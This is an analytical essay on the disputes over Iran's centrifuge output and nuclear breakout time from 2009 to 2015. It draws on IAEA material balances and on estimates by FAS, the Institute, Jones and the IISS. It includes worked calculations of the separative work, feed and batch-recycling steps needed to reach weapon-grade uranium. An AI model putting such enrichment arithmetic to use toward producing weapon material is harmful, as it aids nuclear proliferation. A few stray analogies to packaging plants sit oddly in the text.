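IAEA inspectors record how much uranium hexafluoride enters and leaves the cascades, how enriched it is and how many centrifuges the plant is feeding. They do not collect figures for the separative work of a centrifuge, because the agency accepts that this is commercially sensitive, as Barzashka and Oelrich explained in an article for NEI Magazine. An analyst can estimate the rate of separative work from the inspectors' records using a material balance, a check that what went into a plant equals what came out plus what was lost or held inside.

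The IAEA reported in a footnote that Iran fed 10,412 kg of hexafluoride into the plant between 18 November 2008 and 30 October 2009. Iran took out 814 kg of product and 9,080 kg of tails and "dump material", the gas that operators empty from cascades when something goes wrong. The remaining 518 kg, which engineers call hold-up, was still inside the plant, mostly in cold traps, which freeze gas out of the pipes.

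We can use the balance to calculate the share of uranium-235 in the tails, which the footnote does not give. The feed contained 74.0 kg of uranium-235 (applying the percentage to the mass of hexafluoride, which does not change the final share). At the 3.49 percent that inspectors had measured a year earlier, the product contained 28.4 kg. If the hold-up was all natural uranium, it contained 3.7 kg. That leaves 41.9 kg in 9,080 kg of tails and dump material, or 0.46 percent, the figure that the FAS analysts published.

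| Stream | Mass (kg of UF6) | Share of uranium-235 | V(x) | Mass × V(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 814 | 3.49% | 3.088 | 2,514 |
| Tails and dump material | 9,080 | 0.46%, calculated | 5.323 | 48,336 |
| Hold-up | 518 | 0.711%, assumed | 4.869 | 2,522 |
| Feed | 10,412 | 0.711% | 4.869 | 50,695 |

Adding the first three rows and subtracting the fourth gives 2,677 SWU by weight of hexafluoride, or 1,810 by weight of uranium. Over the 347-day period, the uranium figure equals about 1,904 SWU a year. The IAEA (2009) counted 3,936 machines being fed on 1 February, and its later reports gave 4,920 at the end of May, 4,592 in August and 3,936 again in November. Dividing 1,904 by the average of these four counts, 4,346, gives 0.44 SWU per machine, which is the FAS result.

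At that rate, Fordow's 3,000 machines would produce 1,320 SWU a year. With tails of 0.46 percent, a kilogram of 90 percent uranium takes 160 SWU and a significant quantity takes 4,450, so the plant would need about 3.4 years, the figure in NEI Magazine. The four years in the *Bulletin* implies tails nearer 0.3 percent. In September, before Iran had given any details of the plant, FAS's *Calculating Output of the New Iranian Uranium Enrichment Plant* had also estimated "over four years", assuming 0.5 SWU per machine and 6,400 SWU for one bomb. The 6,400 SWU figure implies tails of about 0.2 percent, which would suit a commercial plant better than a state trying to build a bomb quickly.

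### The Institute's calculation

Albright and Brannan estimated an average rate of 0.6 to 0.7 SWU at Natanz over nine months of 2009, which they called "undoubtedly too low". They thought 1.0 to 1.5 SWU was reasonable for new cascades at Fordow. They assumed tails of 0.5 percent, higher than at Natanz, because Iran had plenty of uranium but few centrifuges, and because other states had made the same choice when they first produced bomb material.

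With those tails, a kilogram of uranium enriched to 90 percent takes 154 SWU. Fordow would then make 12 to 14 kg a year at the lower pair of rates and 20 to 29 kg at the higher pair, which matches the ranges they published. They estimated that one weapon needs 15 to 25 kg, depending on the design, plus up to 20 percent for losses in manufacture, so Fordow would take roughly a year to make enough for one bomb.

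The table changes one assumption at a time to get from the FAS calculation to the Institute's. It uses 20 kg per bomb, the middle of the Institute's range, and 1.0 SWU, the bottom of the Institute's range for Fordow.

| Assumptions | SWU per kg at 90% | Uranium per bomb | SWU per machine | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAS, tails of 0.46% | 160 | 27.8 kg | 0.44 | 3.4 years |
| Tails raised to 0.5% | 154 | 27.8 kg | 0.44 | 3.2 years |
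| Less uranium per bomb | 154 | 20 kg | 0.44 | 2.3 years |
| Higher rate | 154 | 20 kg | 1.0 | 1.0 year |

The time falls by a factor of 2.3 with the higher rate, 1.4 with the smaller bomb and only 1.04 with the higher tails. The terms multiply, so the order of the changes doesn't affect these factors. The tails matter more when the starting figure is lower. Going from 0.4 to 0.5 percent cuts the time by a tenth, and going from 0.3 to 0.5 percent cuts it by a fifth, which accounts for most of the difference between the *Bulletin*'s "four years" and the later 3.4.

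The amount of uranium assumed per bomb is easy to overlook because it has nothing to do with centrifuges. Iran Watch's *Fordow's Nuclear Potential* (2009) used 0.5 SWU per machine, close to the FAS rate, but assumed 16 kg per bomb and estimated two years. With 27.8 kg per bomb and the same 200 SWU per kilogram, the estimate would have been 3.7 years.

In *Calculating the Capacity of Fordow*, Barzashka defended the larger amount, 28 kg. She argued that a bomb using less uranium needs a more sophisticated design, which takes longer to develop and would almost certainly need a test, so Iran would lose the time it saved on enrichment. This is a fair point about the total time needed to build a weapon, but breakout time covers only producing the uranium, and the inspection data could not show whether a bomb would need 16 kg or 28 kg.

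Both sides also multiplied by 3,000 machines, although every cascade at Natanz then had 164, and sixteen cascades of that size hold 2,624. If Iran had built Fordow's cascades the same size, all the times in the table would be 14 percent longer.

### Logbooks, load cells and dump tanks

The two sides disagreed about the current rate at Natanz before they disagreed about Fordow. One reason was that the IAEA published two sets of figures for the same eleven months. Iran's running estimate, based on its logbooks, was 924 kg of product. The second figure, 814 kg, came from the load cells that weigh the cylinders, which inspectors had calibrated independently. The two figures for feed were almost the same.

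Barzashka and Oelrich preferred the load cells and argued that the logbooks had been shown to overstate product. They objected that the Institute's 0.6 to 0.7 rested on logbook output, tails of 0.4 percent and a machine count that ignored changes during the year. According to the logbooks, Natanz produced about 83 kg of hexafluoride a month, or 996 kg a year. With tails of 0.4 percent, this takes about 2,450 SWU. Dividing by the November count of 3,936 machines gives 0.62, which is within the Institute's range, while dividing by the average count gives 0.56. A full material balance on the logbook figures, which also accounts for the feed, gives 0.51. The choice of logbook or load cell therefore explains less of the gap between 0.44 and 0.62 than the other two assumptions together.

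Inspectors took a physical inventory at the end of November 2009, and the amount of product they found was closer to the logbook figure than to the load-cell figure. The IAEA verified that Natanz had produced 1,808 kg since it opened, up from 839 kg a year earlier, so the plant had made 969 kg in between. This period was 23 days longer than the one in dispute, and at the logbook rate of 2.75 kg a day, the extra days add about 63 kg. Adding this to both estimates gives 987 kg for the logbooks and 877 kg for the load cells. The logbooks were therefore about 2 percent too high and the load cells about 9 percent too low.

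The likely reason is the hold-up. Load cells weigh only what reaches a cylinder, and the IAEA had noted that the material in the traps included some low-enriched uranium. Treating all the trapped material as natural feed leaves out work that the centrifuges had done. Applying the same balance to the verified totals (11,184 kg of feed and 969 kg of product enriched to 3.47 percent) gives 0.49 SWU per machine. The FAS figure was about 10 percent below this, and the Institute's "undoubtedly too low" range was 20 to 40 percent above it.

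Iran's accounts did understate the hold-up, which is a different fault from overstating the product. Iran told the agency about the underestimate in August 2010, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2010). Inspectors closed the balance for the disputed year only in November 2010, after Iran had revised its figure. The choice of data made little difference for the period between late November 2009 and early August 2010, when the logbooks recorded 995 kg of product and the load cells 980 kg, and the hold-up had shrunk to 102 kg.

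The analysts also disagreed about the tails. Albright and Brannan (2009), in *Further Comments Regarding the BAS Article on Fordow*, put them at about 0.4 percent uranium-235, citing Iranian declarations and environmental samples. They thought the published data were too incomplete to calculate a uranium-235 balance, and that the FAS analysts had "forced" one by adjusting the tails to 0.46 percent. Barzashka and Oelrich answered that they had only applied conservation of mass. They added that the samples showed particles depleted down to 0.4 percent, which is weak evidence of the average.

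The material in the dump tanks explains the difference between the two figures. In July 2010 Albright and colleagues reported that by November 2009 the tanks held 2,026 kg of hexafluoride enriched to at least 0.97 percent. All the material fed into Natanz by then, minus the product, averaged 0.45 percent. Without the dump material, the average is about 0.39 percent. Both groups were right, but the Institute was describing the cascades' tails and the FAS analysts were describing the average of all non-product material.

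The right figure depends on the analyst's purpose. The Institute later estimated that about a tenth of the plant's total separative work had been done on gas that ended up in the dump tanks. Iran could not use that work unless it fed the gas through the centrifuges again, so the lower rate is better for predicting how fast a plant accumulates product.

Albright and Brannan also tested the FAS rate by using it to predict the plant's output. At 0.44 SWU per machine per year, 3,936 machines would supply 1,732 SWU a year, enough for 704 kg of product with tails of 0.4 percent, but the plant was making 996 kg. Barzashka and Oelrich replied that the test mixed figures from different calculations. With their own tails figure and the average machine count, the rate predicts about 854 kg a year, and the load cells recorded the equivalent of 856 kg a year. They acknowledged that this agreement shows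 only that their arithmetic was consistent, because they had derived the rate from the same measurements. The physical inventory was a better test, since neither side had used it.

### Machines that the inspectors counted as running

Inspectors reported how many centrifuges Iran was feeding on the day they visited. The Institute's Albright and Brannan suspected that many of these machines were broken or idle, especially in the older cascades, so the working ones were performing better than the average implied. They noted that from June to October 2009, output stayed at 2.75 kg a day while the number of machines being fed fell from about 4,920 to 3,936. If a fifth of the machines could drop out without reducing output, they could not have been contributing much.

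Barzashka and Oelrich replied that, on the logbook figures, the rate per machine would have doubled from 0.46 to 1.0 SWU within a few months, which they found implausible. On the load-cell figures, it rose only from 0.43 to 0.49. A shift in the product's enrichment from 3.5 to 3.8 percent would account for that whole increase, and nobody had measured the enrichment over such short periods. They also noted that the feed rose slightly, from 30.4 to 31.05 kg a day, while the number of machines fell, so the plant may have had more centrifuges than it could supply with gas.

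They accepted that the count was uncertain but thought this had little effect. Using the lowest count in each period would raise their rate only to 0.47. The rate would reach the Institute's figures only if half or more of the machines that inspectors had listed were idle, and they saw no evidence of that apart from the output figures.

A later report partly supported the Institute. In the annex to the UN Security Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2010), the IAEA counted 4,816 machines in the cascades being fed on 5 November 2010 and added that some were "possibly not being fed", without saying how many.

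For Fordow, however, the FAS analysts did not need to know how many machines were actually enriching. They proposed to multiply the planned number of installed machines by a rate per machine. A rate calculated by dividing a plant's total output by all its counted machines already accounts for idle ones, so it can be applied to a new plant with a similar share of idle machines. A rate per enriching machine would have to be multiplied by a count of enriching machines, which nobody had for Fordow or Natanz. Similarly, output per installed bonder should be multiplied by the number of bonders installed, and output per busy bonder by the number busy.

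### What Natanz did next

Even if 0.44 had been exactly right for 2009, applying it to a plant due to open in 2011 would have been a forecast. Albright and Brannan thought this forecast was almost certainly too low, because Iran was learning how to build and run cascades. Barzashka and Oelrich replied in NEI Magazine that Iran had been operating IR-1s for seven years and was unlikely to solve its problems overnight. If Iran did improve suddenly, they wrote, their forecast for Fordow would be wrong but their estimate for Natanz would stand.

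Iran's centrifuge performance did improve suddenly. *Performance of the IR-1 Centrifuge at Natanz* (Albright and Walrond, 2011) gives the Institute's series for the plant from December 2007 to August 2011. It has two figures for each reporting period, evidently the same output divided by the number of machines at the start and at the end. The averages were between 0.49 and 0.64 SWU from February to October 2009, then 0.88 and 0.92 in the next period, which ended in January 2010. They stayed near 0.9 until that summer and had fallen to 0.74 by August 2011.

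The series is "minimal" because it leaves out the work in the dump tanks. It also depends on Iran's quarterly estimates. The IAEA's physical inventories provide a check, because the difference between consecutive verified totals gives the feed and product for roughly a year. The last of these totals comes from IAEA (2012). The rates in the table come from a material balance for each year, assuming the third year's product was enriched to 3.5 percent. The machine count for that year is Albright and Walrond's, and the other two are averages of the IAEA's counts.

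| Period | Feed (kg of UF6) | Product (kg of UF6) | Average machines | SWU per machine | Institute's range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2008 to Nov 2009 | 11,184 | 969 | 4,346 | 0.49 | 0.49 to 0.64 |
| Nov 2009 to Oct 2010 | 13,597 | 1,327 | 3,854 | 0.85 | 0.78 to 0.99 |
| Oct 2010 to Oct 2011 | 20,946 | 1,736 | 5,860 | 0.67 | 0.74 to 0.90 |

The balances are slightly lower than the Institute's series but have the same shape. They also show that most of the Institute's later figures for 2009 are below the 0.6 to 0.7 range it had called too low at the time.

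The Institute's forecast was right about the direction. The rate rose by about 70 percent in the year after the dispute, and the FAS analysts were among those who documented the rise. In January 2011 they reported that the centrifuges were performing 60 percent better than the year before, according to Eurasia Review's *Report Shows Iran Improved Uranium Enrichment In 2010*. According to the report, this could shorten Iran's time to a bomb by as much as 60 percent. But a plant that works 60 percent faster finishes in about 62 percent of the time, so the better rate alone would shorten Iran's time by about 38 percent.

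The Institute's estimate of 1.0 to 1.5 SWU proved too high. Natanz reached 0.99 in one period, but only if the whole output is divided by the number of machines running at the start, which was smaller than the number running later. No yearly average reached 1.0, which Albright and Walrond described as the level that Iran would probably like to achieve. At the 2010 rate of 0.85, 3,000 machines at Fordow would have needed 21 months to produce a significant quantity with tails of 0.46 percent, about half the FAS estimate of 3.4 years. With tails of 0.5 percent, they would have needed about 14 months to produce 20 kg, slightly more than the Institute's estimate of one year.

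Fordow never provided a test. In September 2010 Iran changed the design to twelve cascades for production and four for research, and two months later the plant still had no centrifuges. When Iran began enriching there, it produced uranium enriched to 19.7 percent from feed that was already enriched.

The fast rise does not show that the operators were learning steadily. According to the Institute's series, average output per centrifuge reached 0.69 to 0.80 in mid-2008, then dropped to around 0.5 after Iran added machines. A forecaster in late 2009 who looked only at the previous year would have missed the earlier, higher output. The operators also got less from each machine in 2011, although they had more experience than ever.

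### Lost centrifuges and rising output

While the rate was rising, Iran removed and replaced about 1,000 IR-1s at Natanz, in late 2009 or early 2010. In *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) worked this out from the IAEA's reports. The losses were concentrated in A26, the second of the plant's eighteen-cascade modules. Iran was feeding twelve of A26's cascades in June 2009, ten in August and six in November, and by the end of January 2010 it had disconnected eleven. The first module, A24, kept running almost in full.

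Stuxnet is malicious software that takes over the industrial controllers that set the speed of electric motors. In one of its attack sequences, it drives the motors up to 1,410 hertz for fifteen minutes, waits about 27 days, then slows them towards 2 hertz for fifty minutes before restoring the normal 1,064. It also switches off warnings to the operators. Albright and colleagues noted that 1,064 hertz matched the IR-1's design speed and that its aluminium rotor would probably fly apart near 1,410. But they found no confirmation that Natanz used the two makes of equipment that Stuxnet looks for, and they could not rule out a batch of badly made centrifuges. Even without sabotage, up to 10 percent of IR-1s break each year, according to officials close to the IAEA.

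Between late November 2009 and the end of January 2010, Natanz made 257 kg of enriched hexafluoride. That was 3.8 kg a day, up from 2.75 kg in the months before, from slightly fewer machines. Albright and Walrond suggest that the cascades which kept running had been the better ones all along. This could explain the higher average output per machine, but not why total output rose by more than a third, because shutting down weak cascades adds no product.

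Most of the rise from 0.49 to 0.85 came from a higher feed rate. Iran fed each cascade an average of about 47 grams of hexafluoride an hour in the year to November 2009 and 73 grams an hour the next year. The second figure is slightly above the maximum of 70 that Aghazadeh had given on television in 2006, if he meant hexafluoride. Feed per machine increased by 54 percent and separative work per kilogram of feed by 12 percent, which together account for the rise.

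This fits Barzashka and Oelrich's suggestion that gas limited output in 2009 more than centrifuges did. It also fits the Institute's suspicion about idle machines, because plant totals cannot show whether all the machines ran at two thirds of the full feed rate or only two thirds of them ran at the full rate. At the 2010 feed rate, the gas used in 2009 would have kept about 2,800 machines busy instead of 4,346. Each would then have done about 0.76 SWU, so even this favourable reading leaves the 2009 rate below 1.0.

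The gain faded when Iran started feeding more cascades. The average number of machines rose by about 2,000 in the year to October 2011, but the plant's separative work increased by only about 620 SWU, or 0.31 SWU per added machine. An analyst who multiplied the added machines by the 2010 average output per machine would have predicted nearly three times that increase. Feed per machine fell only slightly, so the main cause this time was poorer separation. Albright and Walrond think part of the excess feed ended up in the dump tanks as machines vibrated or broke. They list several possible causes: the troubled module coming back into use, centrifuges nearing five years old, poor manufacture, and Stuxnet damage that shortened machines' lives without breaking them at once. They say the data are too general to distinguish between these causes.

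Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, read the same period differently, calling the evidence for Stuxnet's impact circumstantial and inconclusive. She argued that the attack may even have benefited Iran on balance. Her main evidence was the IAEA's physical inventories, which showed the plant's performance increasing every year. She allowed that growth might have been faster without the attack, but said "it is evident that there was no setback" (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran’s nuclear program?*). She argued that the attack made Iran more careful about protecting its plants, while the rest of the world believed the programme had stalled.

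The verified totals support her on output. Natanz produced hexafluoride at an annual rate of about 960 kg in the first of the three years, 1,470 kg in the second and 1,740 kg in the third. Jones, in *Facing the Reality of Iran as a De Facto Nuclear State*, similarly found that production had doubled since 2009, contrary to the popular belief that cyber-attacks had crippled the plant. The one visible stoppage was short. Iran was feeding no cascades on 16 November 2010, but six days later it told the agency that 28 were running again. Albright, Stricker and Walrond (2010), in *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report*, speculated that Stuxnet might have caused the stoppage. At the average rate from early August to the end of October, a week without enrichment would have reduced output by about 31 kg.

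The Institute did not dispute the rise in output. Albright and colleagues argued that it hid the damage, because the operators could quickly replace broken machines in the most important cascades, and that Iran may still have produced less than it had planned. They and Barzashka therefore disagree about how much Natanz would have produced without the attack. In November 2009 the plant had 8,692 centrifuges installed and was feeding 3,936. Another twelve cascades in A26, with 1,968 machines, were under vacuum and apparently ready to run. Feeding them would have raised 2010 output by almost a fifth if each machine had done 0.31 SWU, as the machines added later did, and by half if each had done 0.85 SWU. But Iran had begun to take those cascades out of use by August 2009, and the inspection reports do not show whether it did so because of sabotage, poor manufacture or a shortage of feed.

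## Two months or six: the breakout dispute of 2011

By 2011 analysts had nearly stopped arguing about Natanz's total enrichment capacity, which was 4,300 to 4,600 SWU a year. But published breakout timelines still ranged from two months to more than two years.

Gregory Jones, an analyst at the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, calculated a breakout time of two months. The Institute estimated six months. The International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London think tank, estimated over two years, although its figure included the time to build the bomb. Jones (2011) argued in *Recalibrating Tehran's Nuclear Breakout Capability* that even the gap between two and six months was diplomatically large. Six months would leave time for negotiations, whereas inspectors might not detect a two-month breakout right away.

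### Batch recycling

A cascade at Natanz enriched natural uranium to 3.5 percent uranium-235, multiplying the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by about five. It has much the same effect on richer feed, so operators can collect the product and send it through the same machines again without changing the pipes, a method known as batch recycling. Three more passes would take the uranium from 3.5 percent to 15.5, then 48.2, then 82.5 percent. Jones quotes a 1988 training course for the IAEA that already described the method as a viable option for a small centrifuge plant.

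Slowing the feed reduces the number of passes, because each centrifuge then separates more sharply. The loss of separative work is very small at first but becomes severe if the feed is too slow. In Glaser's 2008 computer model of an Iranian cascade, two passes were enough, one from 3.5 to 16.3 percent and another from 16.3 to 91 percent. Jones adapted this scheme to use 19.7 percent as the intermediate level, because Iran had been enriching uranium to that level since February 2010 and had 38 kg of it by May 2011.

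The table gives his calculation for 20 kg of weapon-grade uranium at 4,600 SWU a year. We calculated the separative work from his percentages and masses, and dividing it by 12.6 SWU a day reproduces his times.

| Step | Feed | Product | Tails | Separative work | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% to 19.7% | 1,415 kg | 120 kg | 2.0% | 575 SWU | 46 days |
| 19.7% to 90% | 158 kg, including the 38 kg in stock | 20 kg | 9.2% | 153 SWU | 12 days |
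| Filling the cascades and letting them settle | | | | | 4 days |
| Total | | | | | 62 days |

Reaching 19.7 percent takes nearly four fifths of the enrichment time. Jones pointed out that Iran could enrich to that level without clearly breaking its safeguards agreement, since it was already making such material under inspection.

Batch recycling is quick because it wastes uranium. Without a stock of 19.7 percent uranium, it would use about 1,900 kg of 3.5 percent uranium to make 20 kg for a bomb. Jones calculated that a plant designed for the job would need only about 600 kg, because it would leave just 0.4 percent uranium-235 in its tails. But that plant would need roughly 1,310 SWU, or 104 days at the Natanz capacity, while batch recycling would need about 920 SWU, or 73 days. In May 2011 Iran had 2,455 kg of 3.5 percent uranium, enough to make one bomb by batch recycling but not two.

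### Repiping the plant

The IISS published its estimate in February 2011. It concluded that a first weapon would take "over two years under the Pakistan method and one year for the batch method", as quoted in the newspaper *Dawn*. Both figures include at least six months for making the weapon. For the uranium alone, the IISS calculated 84 weeks by the Pakistan method and 26 weeks by the batch method, according to *IISS-NPEC Exchange* (Jones and Fitzpatrick, 2011).

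Jones listed three differences between the IISS's 26 weeks and his own 62 days. The IISS ignored the stock of 19.7 percent uranium, used a capacity of 3,500 SWU a year, and assumed that Iran would need to produce 37.5 kg for a first bomb. Changing these one at a time in his calculation accounts for the whole gap:

| Assumptions | Time |
|---|---|
| Jones's calculation | 62 days |
| No stock at 19.7% | 77 days |
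| Capacity of 3,500 SWU a year | 100 days |
| 37.5 kg of weapon-grade uranium | 184 days, or 26 weeks |

The amount of uranium had the largest effect. The IISS started from the 25 kg significant quantity and added 50 percent for material that a first-time bomb maker would lose in processing. Jones objected that the IAEA's 25 kg already allows for manufacturing losses. He also compared production records for the Hiroshima bomb with an estimate of its uranium content, and concluded that the Americans had lost no more than a few percent. The exact content is still secret, so he inferred it partly from a South African weapon of similar yield. Mark Fitzpatrick of the IISS replied that the losses were temporary, since Iran could recover the material for a second bomb, and that the allowance came from government experts who had worked on weapons. He accepted that the loss in metalworking could be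 below 50 percent.

The IISS's own two figures differ because they assume different enrichment methods, not different capacities or bomb sizes. In *Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program Without Exaggeration or Complacency*, Fitzpatrick (2011) favoured the slower method, a four-stage process that Pakistan had used and whose design Khan had sold. Fitzpatrick thought that a state risking air strikes would choose a process with a record of success over one that nobody was known to have used for a weapon. To use the four-stage process, Iran would have to rearrange the centrifuges at Natanz, which he said would take at least three months.

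Three months is about a quarter of the 58 weeks between the two figures. Part of the rest may come from uranium that sits in containers between stages until operators feed it back in. Fitzpatrick said this hold-up raised the amount of material needed for a first bomb by half. An estimate for a packaging plant that has to change products would likewise need to allow for the changeover and the parts held between steps.

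Jones answered that Iran would hardly choose a method three times slower, since the IISS itself had written that time would be "of the essence" in a breakout. He added that Iran had already tried batch recycling. On 9 February 2010 it began feeding 3.5 percent uranium into a standard cascade at the pilot plant, and two days later the cascade was producing 19.7 percent. Fitzpatrick acknowledged the similarity but doubted that the method would work all the way to 90 percent.

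The Institute agreed with Jones about the pipes. Albright, Brannan and colleagues (2012) wrote in *Preventing Iran from Getting Nuclear Weapons* that Natanz needed "only minor modifications" before it could enrich uranium to weapon grade.

### One pass or two

Jones and the Institute both estimated how long the existing cascades at Natanz would take to produce 20 kg of weapon-grade uranium. Their estimates differed threefold because they disagreed about how those cascades would perform outside normal operation.

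The Institute's September 2011 critique, as Jones quotes it, cited a former IAEA official who thought that going from 20 to 90 percent in one step "may not be possible". Jones relied on Glaser's model, but he also calculated the case where Iran had to run the cascades normally. Two passes would take the uranium from 19.7 to 55.4 percent and then to 86.3 percent, which is still usable in a bomb. This might double the time for the last step from two weeks to four, and it would raise the 19.7 percent uranium needed from about 160 kg to about 360 kg. Iran was on track to have 160 kg by late 2012 but would not have 360 kg until mid-2014.

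Jones concluded that his 62-day estimate was robust because doubling the time for the last step would add only 12 days. But those 12 days don't include the time needed to make the additional feed. With 38 kg in stock, Iran would have to produce about 320 kg of 19.7 percent uranium instead of 120. At Jones's rate, that would take 123 days instead of 46, and the whole run would take about five months. It would also use some 3,800 kg of 3.5 percent uranium, far more than Iran had. The assumption that the last step would work in one pass could therefore account for most of the gap between the two-month and six-month estimates.

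The pilot plant's results could not settle the question. Enriching from 3.5 to 19.7 percent in one pass multiplies the isotope ratio by 6.8, not much more than the cascade's usual factor of five, but going from 19.7 to 90 percent multiplies it by 37. Iran had shown that it could slow the feed a little, but reaching 90 percent required a much larger change.

### Lost capacity and extra feed

The Institute also expected a "great" loss of separative capacity when operators slowed the feed that far. Glaser had calculated a loss of 3 percent when enriching uranium from 16.3 to 91 percent, and Jones noted that this would lengthen his estimate by about a third of a day. The Institute objected that Glaser had modelled a centrifuge producing 2.5 SWU a year, while those at Natanz produced 0.89 or less. Jones called this irrelevant because his calculation used the plant's total capacity, regardless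 of the number of machines.

His reply works for most of the Institute's complaints about broken centrifuges and poorly shaped cascades, since the measured total already reflects them. Natanz had 35 independent cascades, so losing one would reduce its output by about 3 percent. When capacity fell to 4,300 SWU in the summer of 2011, growth in the stock of 19.7 percent uranium kept his estimate at 62 days. But the total was measured while the plant made 3.5 percent uranium, so it does not show what fraction of their capacity the machines would lose at a much lower feed rate. Glaser's 3 percent figure for that loss came from a model of a better machine.

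In the summer of 2011 the pilot plant was making 3.2 kg of 19.7 percent uranium a month, slightly more than the 3.0 kg that a simple separative work calculation predicts. This gives some support to Jones's figure for the longer step, to 19.7 percent, but is little help in checking his figure for the last step.

The remaining technical objection was that Iran's cascades had needed "much more feed than expected" when they started up. The Institute published a chart in which the pilot plant's ratio of feed to product fell from about 31 in May 2010 to about 10 in September 2011. Jones recalculated the first figure as 17, because the IAEA had reported feed up to 21 May but product only up to 7 April. The expected ratio also fell, from about 12 to about 7, when Iran connected another cascade in July 2010 to recover more uranium-235 from the tails.

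Jones did find that by mid-September 2010 the pilot plant had used more hexafluoride than the material balance predicts, 352 kg instead of about 263 kg. He converted the difference to 60 kg of uranium, compared it with the 1,870 kg needed for a bomb, and got an increase of 3.2 percent.

That comparison is too favourable, because the pilot plant had been running one cascade for most of the period and a breakout at Natanz would use the equivalent of 31. If the excess grew in proportion to the feed, Iran would need about 480 kg more for the step to 19.7 percent, which is within the roughly 1,040 kg it had to spare. If each cascade instead needed an extra 30 to 60 kg to start up, the total would be roughly 900 to 1,900 kg, which could exceed the spare stock. The Institute said it did not know what had caused the excess or whether it would recur.

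### An unpublished calculation

Readers could check Jones's arithmetic but not the Institute's, because *Debunking Gregory Jones Again* (Albright and Walrond, 2011) gave no masses, tails or times for each step. Albright and Walrond said that a centrifuge expert had done the calculations with a "fixed plant production model", in which Iran leaves the cascades as they are. They argued that an ordinary separative work calculator gives unreliable results for Natanz, and that Glaser's findings did not apply there. They also cited official breakout estimates from about a year earlier: the US government's was about a year, and Israel's was six months to a year.

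In *Going Nowhere Fast*, Jones (2011) complained that the Institute had lengthened its breakout estimate from "less than six months" in February 2010 to "at least six months", although Iran's stock of 3.5 percent uranium had grown from 1,190 to 3,070 kg. Albright and Walrond attributed the change to a better method and to Iran's problems with breakage and falling output. They described the earlier figures as a worst case, the least time a breakout could take, while Jones called his own figure of two months a best estimate.

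Jones had changed his method too. In 2008 he did not assume ideal cascades because a cascade built to enrich uranium to 3.5 percent has the wrong shape for reaching 90 percent. Glaser's paper persuaded him that operators could make up for the shape by adjusting the flow. His breakout estimate was two to four years in 2008, 8.5 months in February 2010 and two months in 2011, but most of the later drop came from Iran's growing enrichment capacity and uranium stocks.

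Unstated units caused confusion again. In March 2010 the Institute had written that Natanz could make 105 to 130 kg of weapon-grade uranium a year from 3.5 percent feed. Jones calculated 71 to 88 kg and reported the Institute's figures as an error. Albright and Walrond replied that the figures were for the mass of uranium hexafluoride, which accounts for the whole difference, and that the Institute had since adopted a policy of stating its units. Jones responded that another figure in the same paragraph, for natural uranium feed, was correct only if it referred to the mass of uranium.

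### Simulating the cascades

The Institute worked with engineers at the University of Virginia for several years on computer simulations of an Iranian breakout. The team varied the properties of the IR-1 cascades, the stocks of enriched uranium and the number of machines installed or running, and also modelled a secret plant with IR-2m centrifuges (Albright and Burkhard 2020, *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks*).

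The simulations used a modified version of the Pakistani process, which enriches natural uranium to 3.5 percent, then to 20, 60 and 90 percent. A state with enough 3.5 percent uranium can skip the first step, and one with enough near-20 percent uranium can skip the first two. The team did not rely on enriching uranium from 20 to 90 percent in a single pass, which was the most doubtful part of Jones's calculation.

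The process also uses less uranium than batch recycling. Albright and Burkhard estimate that producing 25 kg of weapon-grade uranium takes about 1,250 kg of 3.5 percent material. Because they compare this figure with a stock measured in hexafluoride, it is equivalent to about 845 kg of uranium, or 34 kg per kilogram of product. Jones's method uses 95 kg per kilogram.

As the work went on, the Institute's estimates came down:

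| Date | The Institute's estimate for Iran | Jones's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2011 | At least 6 months | 2 months |
| March 2012 | About 4 months | |
| October 2012 | At least 2 to 4 months | |
| Autumn 2013 | At least 1.0 to 1.6 months | 6 weeks, or 1.4 months |

The March 2012 figure took account of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges then enriching at Natanz. Albright and colleagues said the time could in theory be shorter, but that poor performance and the plant's design would lengthen it. The Iran Primer's *Iran's Enrichment Pace* (2012) reproduces the summary of the October study, which covered Natanz. The quickest results, 2 to 2.3 months, depended on near-20 percent uranium that Iran had been due to convert to another form. The study presents the range as a best estimate of the minimum time, and warns that problems of the kind Iran often had could lengthen a breakout.

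By September 2013, when Jones published *Iran’s Enriched Uranium Stocks Can Produce Enough HEU*, his estimate was within the Institute's range, but he assumed 20 kg per bomb and the Institute assumed 25. Using 25 kg would lengthen his estimate by up to a quarter, to about seven and a half weeks, slightly above the Institute's range.

Most of the drop in estimated breakout time between 2011 and 2013 probably reflects changes in Iran, which had more machines and more enriched uranium each year. The simulations therefore show that a staged process could be about as fast as the one Jones proposed once Iran had enough of both, but not that he was right about 2011. Iran did not make 90 percent enriched uranium in these years, so there was no physical inventory to settle this dispute, unlike the 2009 dispute over output per machine.

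Not everyone accepted the shorter times either. During the nuclear talks that followed, a study with semi-official backing in Iran put breakout at 18 months or more. The Institute for Science and International Security objected that the study counted only the 9,000 or so IR-1s that were enriching and ignored another 9,000 that Iran had installed. Doubling the number of machines would halve an 18-month estimate to nine months. That is still several times the Institute's figure, so the two sides must also have differed about how Iran would use the machines.

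To estimate a plant's output from its total capacity, an analyst must also specify how the operators will run it, including the number of steps, the tails they accept and the material they start with. After the simulations, the Institute built a simpler calculator that estimates breakout time using ideal-cascade arithmetic, then lengthens it to match the simulation results. Albright and Burkhard used it to estimate Iran's breakout time as of late February 2020. They did not know whether Iran's low-enriched uranium averaged 3.5 or 4.5 percent. At 4.5 percent, Iran had enough to go straight to the later steps and would need 3.1 months, or 3.5 months including setup. At 3.5 percent, it would be about 140 kg of hexafluoride short and would also have to enrich some natural uranium. That raised the estimate to 4.6 months, with the same centrifuges and about three weeks for setup.

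## The 2015 nuclear deal: a breakout estimate written into limits on machines

In July 2015 Iran agreed with six world powers and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The agreement, called the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), took effect on 16 January 2016. The negotiators set its enrichment limits by working backwards from a breakout time of one year to how many machines and how much uranium Iran could keep.

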